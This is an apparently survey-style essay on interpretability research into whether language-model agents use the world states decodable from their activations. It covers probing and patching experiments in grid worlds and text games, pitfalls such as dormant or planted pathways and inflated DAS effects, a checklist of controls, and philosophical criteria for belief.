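Suppose an agent in a text game stands next to a locked door, and an experimenter edits the model's activations to encode that the door is open. If the agent walks away, the model may not be using the edited state. But the agent may also be pursuing another goal, or the model may have read again in the latest observation that the door is locked, or written "the door is locked" in its reasoning and acted on that. Such explanations are much less likely to apply when the model is simply asked, "Is the door open?"

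Goals can interfere, as a study of grid worlds shows. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text grids in which it had to reach a goal square. When a door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves led toward the key. Variables other than goals also matter. In the larger chess model, adding a vector for player skill, without editing the encoded board, raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

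In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove that a model that predicts the next observation from a stored state, but can also read the full history, can predict perfectly even when the stored state is always the same and therefore carries no information. Good predictions are then not evidence that the stored state is informative. For TextWorld and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science tasks, they trained the model to write the state down and then predict with the history hidden, so that every prediction had to rely on the written state. With this training, one-step predictions stayed about as accurate, while the quality of the written states improved by up to 57%.

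In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the agent also receives a list of permitted actions each turn, which reveals what is within reach. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), a fixed search routine that read only this list solved every game in the standard test of unseen games. When the researchers added decoy actions to the list, the routine's success rate fell to 18.7%. They also edited the text given to trained agents. An agent with 7 billion parameters responded more to changes in the observation, while a smaller one trained with the same method responded more to changes in the list. An experimenter who edited an agent's activations only at the observation could therefore miss the text the agent was acting on.

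No published experiment seems to have edited the decoded state of a door or container inside a model playing TextWorld or ALFWorld and then checked the model's next command. The 2021 experiments on TextWorld only decoded states. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trained probes to predict which facts hold after each step of a plan, and *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trained probes on agents that play ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The most detailed evidence on states and actions comes from grid worlds.

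### A decoded map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues let the model see the whole grid because, when some cells were hidden, it backtracked needlessly and walked toward known dead ends. Full visibility avoids these problems but also makes the internal state less necessary, since the model can always re-read the grid.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. A probe with a hidden layer classified up to 75.7% of the cells correctly, while a linear probe reached 39.1% on grids of the same size. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but showed the walls less clearly. They then compared each move with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They infer that many errors come from an inaccurate internal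 map.

This inference is uncertain because there are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so a wrong move can fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map (87% against 82.5% on average), which suggests that the probe misses some of what the model uses.

Their patching experiment is a more direct test. They moved the agent or the goal to a square that changed the best moves, then patched activations between the two runs. They tried patching the tokens of the whole grid, those of the changed cells alone, and the tokens just before and just after the reasoning. Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) changed the action in none of 456 runs. Patching all layers at once always changed the action when applied to the whole grid's tokens or to the token just before the action. When both runs called for the same action,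 patching never changed it.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many layers, but the model may instead have already copied it elsewhere. Patching the whole grid at layer 7 also changes the grid's tokens in every later layer, so the patch's failure suggests that the model no longer needed to read the grid when processing later tokens, perhaps because the reasoning had already described it. The success of patching the grid's tokens at every layer is less informative, because this is almost the same as showing the model a different grid.

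### The belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same model and a similar task. The grid has 9 by 9 cells, and a locked door blocks the way to the goal until the agent has walked over a key. At each step, the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent has the key, but no earlier moves. The model reasons in writing and then chooses left, right, up or down. The data cover 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. For comparison, the experimenters also had the model choose without reasoning first.

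Probes decoded the state from the last three tokens before the reasoning and from the last three tokens of the reasoning. The table shows their accuracy on states absent from their training data.

| Decoded fact | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

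The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the prompt has just specified whether the agent has the key and displayed the door. The drop in all four scores after reasoning, when the model is about to act, is more interesting.

To compare actions with the decoded state, Okcu and colleagues define a *belief-action gap*. It needs two ingredients. The first is the probes' probability for each possible state s, which serves as the model's estimated belief. The second is a value g for each state, which they infer from the model's own choices. This technique, *inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for values under which the observed choices would make sense. If T(s, a) is the state that results from action a in state s, the gap for the chosen action a is

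R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

E is the average over possible states, weighted by the estimated belief, so the gap is the expected value of the best action minus the expected value of the action taken.

Suppose the probes assign probability 0.75 to position A and 0.25 to position B, and only two actions are worth considering.

| Position | Probability | Value after RIGHT | Value after UP |
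|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |

RIGHT has an expected value of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3, and UP has 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. The gap is 0.5 if the model chooses UP and zero if it chooses RIGHT, even if the agent is really at B and hits a wall. The gap measures whether an action fits the decoded belief, which may be wrong. An agent that knew its position could always reach a value of 4, which is 1 more than the expected value of RIGHT. Okcu and colleagues report this difference separately as the value of perfect state information.

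The actions fit the decoded belief better after reasoning. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, and from 0.514 to 0.288 on the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was right. The decoded belief also became vaguer, which raised the value of perfect state information from 0.214 to 0.314, so the better fit did not come from a more precise belief.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The values come from separate fits before and after reasoning. They predict the model's choices only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Values that fit the choices better also make those choices look more consistent, so part of the drop may come from the better fit. A small gap also doesn't show that the model uses the decoded belief, because the measure involves no intervention.

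Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it answer immediately. The probability of the action it eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through.

For 46 decisions, the model also answered six questions about the current state at such points: whether there was a wall on each side, whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases, so most changes of action didn't come from correcting one of these facts. In three other decisions, the model moved into a wall although it correctly answered that the way was blocked. But these answers came from separate runs, so the model may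 have worked out a fact when asked about it that it hadn't used when choosing the move.

### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues first edited the reasoning to find out what drives the choice. They combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. In 396 such pairs, the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the text, while the action from the decision that supplied the prompt had 0.13 to 0.17.

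Transplanting even the first tenth of the reasoning had this effect. Most early sentences describe the grid, so an early transplant may act as a state edit in words, by describing the agent as being somewhere else. The model would then be following the description in its reasoning rather than the grid in the prompt.

The experimenters could also redirect the choice by adding a sentence stating that the second most probable action was correct. When the action the model would eventually have chosen had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested one. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

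They then edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far.

| Edit | Model chose the intended action |
|---|---|
| Steering toward an action | 3.6% |
| Steering with a random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| Subspace patching | 0% |
| Whole-state patching of all 12 tokens, best layer | 20.8% |

The experiment doesn't test whether the model ignores a decodable state of the world, so these results aren't evidence that it does. The experimenters chose this site because a probe there can predict how strongly the model favors one action over the others. The probe's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. None of the edits targeted the directions that encode the key or the door, so the study leaves open whether changing the decoded state of the door from locked to open would change the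 move.

Okcu and colleagues warn against concluding that the information at this site plays no causal role. They tested only certain layers, directions and subspaces. They also had no positive control, because nobody knows of a steering direction that reliably works in this model. An edit could therefore have failed because the editing method was ineffective, even if the model uses the information.

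The comparison with text edits is also uneven because a patch covers only 12 tokens of reasoning whose median length is 1,480, so the model can usually still read the original argument in the rest. Patching also had modest effects in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, where putting a single state from written reasoning into a run without reasoning recovered the answer for 17% of states in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

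To test the decoded state directly, an experimenter would have the model choose a move without reasoning, from a position where the best move depends on whether the agent has the key. The source run would use the same position, except that the agent would already have the key. The experimenter would patch only the probe's key direction, at every token that reveals whether the agent has the key. If the model uses that direction, the agent should head for the door instead of the key. The same patch should not change the agent's move once the door is open.

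### Beliefs about a target or an opponent

Two studies edited decoded information other than the state of a room or board and then measured actions. *STAGE* (2026) examined OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. Information about the target object can be decoded from the model's activations, but patching them at one layer moved the robot's action toward the new target in only 37 of 100 examples. *STAGE* calls this check preliminary and doesn't conclude that the model ignores the information.

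*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) steered models along the weights of probes that decode beliefs about an opponent. In simple repeated two-player games, steering toward a different belief about the opponent's strategy moved the model's play closer to what that belief calls for in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In a version of Kuhn poker, a small card game with hidden cards, steering gpt-oss-20b toward the belief that its opponent held a higher card did no better than chance. At least in the repeated games, a decoded belief has some influence on what the model does, though much less than the board has in Othello.

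## When an intervention gives the wrong verdict

When an edit to an agent's activations leaves its move unchanged, the model may not use the edited information, or the edit may have failed. An edit can also change the output exactly as predicted even though the model's ordinary answer doesn't depend on the edited direction. This false positive is harder to notice than a false negative because the experimenter has little reason to look further after a success.

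### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a false positive in a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number x, computes the state (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The second number is always 0, so the output always equals the third number, which is x. The first number has no effect on the output.

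Let x be −1 in the base run and 1 in the source run. The base state is (−1, 0, −1), the source state is (1, 0, 1), and the difference between them is (2, 0, 2). Subspace patching along the direction d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 copies only the part of this difference that lies along d:

(d · (2, 0, 2)) d = √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0)

The patched state is (0, 1, −1), so the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. This matches the source run's answer, although the number that normally carries the signal still has its base value.

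| Patch along | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second number | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Third number | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

The first number differs between the runs but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is *dormant*, meaning that it has the same value for every input. Patching along the diagonal between them uses the difference in the first number to change the second to 1, a value that no input produces.

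Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a task called indirect object identification. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives something to someone. The model has to name the recipient, "Mary", whose name has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to attend to the other name. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the signal in the residual stream after layer 8. They also searched inside that layer's MLP, which the earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing.

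The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the repeated name. At 100%, the average lead is zero.

| Patch | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP activation has 3,072 dimensions and the MLP's output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the output. No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there the researchers removed the part that the three most important later heads don't read.

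In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, patching the DAS direction removes almost half of the lead, while replacing the whole activation slightly increases it. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream.

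### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that these results are facts about distributed representations and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them.

They mainly argue that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the small network, the third number is clearly the right direction. But that direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), since adding it leaves the output unchanged. Patching along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output only from −1 to −0.6, a fifth of the full effect.

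This counterexample depends on leaving the remaining direction unscaled, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length one before patching. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it eliminates the loss, because the patched state becomes (−1, 0.8, −0.6) and the output is 1. However, the dormant direction has the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes the test too. Because this network has only one output number, only one connected direction can remain, and the test can't separate good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP has 768 output numbers, so the test can be informative there.

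Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. They add that the score can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the name's lead falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share one signal, so a component that removes half of the lead matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

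In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed facts that GPT2-XL had learned, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only return the source run's answer. Their objection doesn't apply to the names task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

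The remaining dispute is about interpretation. We can also write the small network's output as x − x + x, where the first x comes through (1, 1, 0)/√2, the −x through (1, −1, 0)/√2, and the last x through the third number. Described this way, the supposedly dormant direction is active in every run, and another direction cancels it. Both papers acknowledge this. Wu and colleagues conclude that one network can have several valid descriptions, while Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that real models contain so many perfectly cancelling pairs. Either way, a successful patch along such a direction is poor evidence that the model's ordinary answer depends on it, because its contribution cancels out in an ordinary run.

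### Activations the model never produces

The patched state (0, 1, −1) cannot occur in an ordinary run of the small network. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues show that common interventions often produce unnatural activations in real models too.

Copying part of an activation from one run into another can produce an unnatural activation, even when each coordinate is within its normal range. Suppose the natural activations for some state fill a disc of radius r. One run has the activation (r, 0) and another has (0, r), both measured from the center. Copying the first coordinate from the first run into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center and therefore outside the disc.

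Grant and colleagues found that edited activations differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural activations differed from each other. This held for all three methods they tested: DAS, reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and adding average differences. For the last method, they replicated Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps, so that result directly concerns entities and their attributes.

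Such a difference is harmless if later layers ignore it. It is *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that ordinary runs don't use, or changes behavior that the experimenter isn't checking. Activating such a pathway doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues stress that the tag swaps may still be valid. The recovery of accuracy after the double swap remains good evidence for tags.

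A partial remedy is to add a term to the DAS training objective that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same values of the hypothesized variables. In a model with seven billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering the method's accuracy. But it reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and doesn't show which kind was present.

### Planted pathways

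In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting the wrong mechanism themselves. They added units to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B that respond only when

u · x > (the largest value of u · x on any test text) + a margin

where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a chosen direction. The units are silent on every test text, so they don't affect the model's ordinary answers. If a patch pushes x far enough along u, they turn on and can change the answer. Switching them off afterwards shows whether a successful patch needed them.

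The main tasks were subject-verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") and gender ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he"). Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

They first tested whether wrong-mechanism successes lie further from natural activations than genuine ones. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and a related local measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models, which is worse than guessing. Neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. A likely reason is that a planted pathway allows a small, ordinary-looking edit to change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. An activation that looks natural where the experimenter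 edits it therefore does not guarantee that the mechanism is natural.

Checking neurons further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron in natural runs that give the same answer, then repeated the patched run with every neuron confined to its range and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some of these cases, but no method worked reliably on Qwen2.5-7B's gender task.

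DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. For pathways that push neurons out of range, the table shows the share of DAS's successes in which these pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead. Each range in the table covers three ways of building the pathway.

| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
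| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS searches for the direction that most easily produces the desired answer, and on the gender task that was usually the planted one. On GPT-2, penalizing unnatural downstream activity during training reduced the planted pathways' share of gender-task successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when Liu and Chen also barred DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its successes on the gender task still came from planted pathways.

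These percentages don't measure how common such pathways are in ordinary models. To estimate that, Liu and Chen applied the downstream test to unmodified models and added indirect object identification as a third task. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. But when they barred DAS from using its usual direction and the one or four strongest components of the activations in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on agreement (49 of 154 and 47 of 155) and 12% to 14% on gender depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway.

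The low rates are only partly reassuring. The same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes on planted pathways that push neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% on planted pathways that keep every neuron in range. It would therefore miss nearly all natural pathways that stay in range.

### Learned effects larger than the whole

Another warning sign is a learned direction that changes the output more than replacing the entire activation does. This happens often. On the grammar tasks in *CausalGym*, the median DAS score is two to three times the whole-state patching score.

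Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each number in the activation. For small changes, patching everything changes the output by w · Δ, while patching along a direction d of length one changes it by

(w · d)(d · Δ)

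If we split the activation into orthogonal directions, these effects add up to w · Δ. One effect can exceed the total only if another is negative. In the dormant-pathway network, for example, the three directions contribute 2, −2 and 2, and patching the whole state gives their sum, 2.

How far a direction can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. For a single pair of runs with a positive total effect, the largest possible ratio is

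½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees this is 1.2, and at 80 degrees it is 3.4. The network therefore determines how large the excess can be, but whether a method exploits this depends on its training objective. The usual DAS objective rewards any increase in the source answer's probability, so it favors directions that leave out whatever would lower that probability.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this just before the output, where whole-state patching has the same effect as replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on movie reviews, the DAS direction changed the answer 3.0 times as much as replacing the input did. Across six small models, the ratio was between 2.0 and 4.8. When they changed only the objective, so that DAS aimed to match the effect of replacing the input, it came close to doing so across fourteen models, which indicates that most of the excess came from the objective.

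The problem also affects claims about where information is located. Inside the network, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most sites, including some where whole-state patching had no significant effect. A researcher who saw only the DAS results could conclude that a word's activation holds an entity's state even when the model uses nothing relevant from that activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching at the same site alongside every learned effect. This comparison can reveal inflated effects but can miss dormant pathways, since patching the bad direction in the small network has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

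### Maps that can fit anything

DAS rotates the activation space before patching, which assumes that the model encodes each variable in a linear subspace. Some information may have a more complicated format, so an experimenter could replace the rotation with a flexible non-linear map. They would apply the map to the activation, swap the part that represents the variable, and then invert the map.

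*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task if there is no limit on the map. The proof also assumes that different inputs give different activations in every layer, that every possible output results from some activation in each layer, and that the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.

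If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the entire input. An unrestricted map can then identify the two inputs from their activations, compute the hypothesized algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. A network could therefore score perfectly on "contents of the chest" without ever computing the contents of the chest, because the map does that computation.

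The experiments show that ordinary training can find such maps. On indirect object identification, a non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. But accuracy was low when the test texts used different names from the training texts. Testing on new entities therefore detects at least some of these maps.

Linear maps followed the model's own progress during training much more closely than nonlinear maps did. They still need a control, because their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own, and Arora and colleagues found that even DAS along a single direction had some effect in a newly initialized Pythia-1B. Restricting the map to linear functions could miss a state that the model uses, but lifting the restriction makes success almost meaningless. Researchers face the same problem when they choose between simple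 and powerful probes.

### Copies and compensation

False negatives often come from redundancy. Suppose a model stores two copies of the information that a box is empty. Each contributes −0.5 to the score for "apple", for a total of −1, and the model outputs "apple" only if the score is positive. Deleting one copy leaves −0.5, so the answer stays the same and the copy looks unimportant. But if a copy contributes +1 in a source run where the box holds an apple, patching in that value gives −0.5 + 1 = +0.5 and changes the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, with any number of copies, patching any one of them can change the output even when deleting any one of them does not.

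Patching can also fail. If each of three copies contributes −1 for an empty box and +1 for an apple, patching one copy only raises the score from −3 to −1, which still favors "empty". An experimenter who suspects copies should edit them together. The failed attempts to remove tags at the box label did not do this.

Later layers can also make up for a missing signal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when one attention layer's output was deleted while a language model was recalling facts, another layer compensated. Suppose a head contributes 2 logits to the correct answer's lead of 3. Deleting it should leave a lead of 1, but if a later head then adds 1.5, the lead is 2.5 and the deleted head seems to contribute only 0.5. The experimenter can measure the deleted head's direct contribution by holding the later components at their values from the base run.

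Some of this compensation has ordinary causes. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most probable word, so they may lower it less after an edit weakens that word's score. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to layer normalization. Layer normalization rescales the activation before later components use it, so removing one contribution gives the others more weight.

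The size of the edit could also explain why later layers compensate for it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in a vision model by comparing deleting a block's output with making random changes of equal size. The compensation depended on what the block had computed, not just on the size of the change. The same control would suit experiments on entity states, where nobody has yet measured how much later layers restore after an edit.

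### The wrong place or the wrong size

Information moves as a model processes a text, so an edit can come too late or in the wrong place. Arora and colleagues traced this movement in Pythia-1B with sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", after which "any" is a better continuation than "some". The effect of the negation moved from "No" to "that" in the early layers, then to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in later ones. Editing "No" in a late layer would barely change the model's output, even though the model uses the negation.

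If patching the whole state at a site changes the answer and a smaller edit there doesn't, the site is right and the problem is the direction or size of the edit. Jiang used whole-state patching this way in Mamba-130M, a small model fine-tuned to track parity and nested brackets. On both tasks, patching the whole state at the relevant token in a late layer recovered about 98% of the difference between the two runs, so the site mattered even if deleting a single probe direction might have suggested otherwise.

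An edit that is too weak leaves the answer unchanged even if its direction is right, and one that is too strong can damage the output or activate an unrelated pathway. Even setting a number to zero can be too strong. Suppose a number is 6 when the box is empty and 4 when it holds an apple. Zero is on the apple side, five times as far from the midpoint as either natural value, so it is not neutral. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures deletions on a similar scale and finds that some fall well outside the natural range. Replacing the number with its average over many texts is usually milder, but the experimenter still has to check where that average falls.

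### One vector, opposite effects

A steering vector can also work in the setting where the experimenter found it and fail elsewhere. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a linear probe on general factual questions to predict, from the token just before the answer, whether the answer is "Yes" or "No", then steered along the probe's direction.

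In an empty prompt, steering made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras, as intended. When the researchers placed a long role-play before the same questions, the same steering made "No" more likely. In the role-play, the model appears to describe the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. After a conversation about whether the model is conscious, steering worked in the same direction as in an empty prompt, so passing the test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee passing it in another.

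Lampinen and colleagues included prompts in the probe's training data that tell the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. This should have made the direction more robust, but it didn't prevent the reversal. They haven't established the mechanism behind the reversal. A simpler case is the Othello model's direction for "black", which changes its meaning with every turn.

A direction that means "the door is locked" in a short description might have a different effect after twenty turns of a game. Averaging over both settings could hide the effect and lead the experimenter to conclude that the model doesn't use the information. It is safer to report each setting separately.

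### What this means for entity experiments

Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of task. Among these experiments, only Grant and colleagues' replication of the tag swaps edited entities and attributes paired in a text. Liu and Chen used agreement, gender and the choice between two names. Wu and colleagues studied the choice between two names, and Makelov and colleagues studied both that choice and recalled facts. Sutter and colleagues added a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, and Tanyel and Ayvaz used grammar, sentiment and remembered facts about cities.

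The algebra applies to any task, but the rates may differ between tasks. The planted pathways took over more easily on gender than on agreement, where Liu and Chen consider the natural signal stronger. False positives could therefore be more likely when the model encodes an entity state only faintly. Planting silent pathways in a model that solves the boxes task would test this directly.

### A checklist

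| Check | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Report whole-state patching at the same site | A learned direction has more effect than anything the network put there |
| Repeat the patch with later neurons confined to their natural ranges | The edit works through a pathway that ordinary runs don't use |
| Run the same search on an untrained network and with arbitrary answers | The method produces the answer by itself |
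| Test on new entities, objects and sentence forms | The map has memorized the training texts |
| Compare with random edits of the same size | Any disturbance would have had the same effect |
| Edit all suspected copies together | A second copy hides the effect of changing the first |
| Hold later components at their base-run values | Later layers restore what the edit removed |
| Try several layers and tokens, starting with the whole state | The information has moved, or has not yet arrived |
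| Vary the size of the edit and show the natural range beside it | The edit is too weak to matter or strong enough to do damage |
| Report both the logit difference and the share of changed answers | A threshold hides a real shift, or a small shift looks like a change of answer |
| Repeat the edit in each kind of context and report the results separately | Opposite effects cancel in the average |
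| Include an edit that is known to work in the same model | A faulty method looks like unused information |

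## What a demonstrated use contributes to a claim of belief

Suppose an experiment passes every check on that list. The experimenter changes what a model encodes about a box from "holds an apple" to "empty", and the model stops mentioning the apple. Whether this supports the claim that the model believed the apple was in the box, and no longer does, depends partly on what beliefs are, which philosophers dispute.

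If beliefs are internal states, there is a short argument that use is necessary:

1. A belief represents the world as being some way and guides what its holder says and does.
2. Information that a probe can decode but that has no effect on what the model says or does guides nothing.
3. Therefore such information is not a belief.

A belief must be able to guide what someone does, but it may never actually do so. A person can believe for years that there is a spare key under a flowerpot and never act on it, though the belief would guide them if they lost their own key. So a state that doesn't affect one answer could still be a belief, and only a state that would affect no answer at all is ruled out.

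*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* illustrates the second premise with a pond. If you throw in block letters that spell a word, someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Some philosophers require less for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On such a view, a good probe is strong evidence that a model represents the box. The argument still applies to belief, though, because a belief also has to guide its holder.

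The argument doesn't show that use is sufficient for belief. The model with two numbers outputs 3a, so it fully uses a, but hardly anyone would say that multiplying a number by three involves a belief about an apple.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. The criteria are meant for a general representation of truth, which a model would use to mark any sentence as true or false. An entity state is narrower, for example that a box is empty after its only apple is removed, but each criterion has a counterpart for it.

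| Criterion | Requirement | Test on the box |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | After a plain sentence removes the apple, the probe's output is "empty" |
| Coherence | Decoded states agree across rewordings and logical combinations | "The apple is in Box 2" and "Box 2 contains the apple" get the same value, and "Box 2 does not contain the apple" gets the opposite one |
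| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across subjects | The same probe works for drawers, beakers and rooms |
| Use | The model's output depends on the state as it would on a belief | Editing "holds an apple" to "empty" changes the answers to "Is anything in it?" and "Can you take the apple?" |

All four requirements come in degrees. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model does well. Herrmann and Levinstein require it only on easy questions, just as someone interpreting an unknown language would start with statements about rain rather than monetary policy. Accuracy alone is not enough, because many other properties coincide with truth in any usable set of examples. In earlier work, they tested probes that distinguished true from false statements about common facts more than 80% of the time. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital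 of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe for the apple could fail in the same way if it had learned only that "apple" and "Box 2" appear in the same sentence.

Experimenters can test coherence without knowing the right answer. If a text never says what a sealed box contains, a model's confidence that the box holds an apple and its confidence that the box doesn't should add up to one. But coherence is also not enough to identify a belief. In a story about Bob, a state that encodes what Bob thinks is in the box could be just as coherent as one that encodes what is really there.

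Uniformity is the least convincing requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it makes a representation useful to the people who study it, and they cite some weak evidence that current models lack it. They also count a reversal in a direction's meaning from one subject to another as a different way of decoding. The direction for "black" in the Othello model fails this test because its meaning reverses every turn, while the directions for "mine" and "yours" keep theirs. The model is the same in both cases and only the experimenters' labels differ, so a failure of uniformity may reflect the choice of probe. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model with a more piecemeal way of tracking truth would still have beliefs in some sense.

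They illustrate use with an imagined edit to a model that is advising someone about to go out in the rain. The model recommends an umbrella until the edit makes it treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and then it recommends a newspaper. It is hard to say how an edit should change a model's answers, because that depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, but the two say different things. After an edit that makes a model represent a box as empty, the model should answer "no" to "Is anything in it?", unless it was instructed to give the opposite answer.

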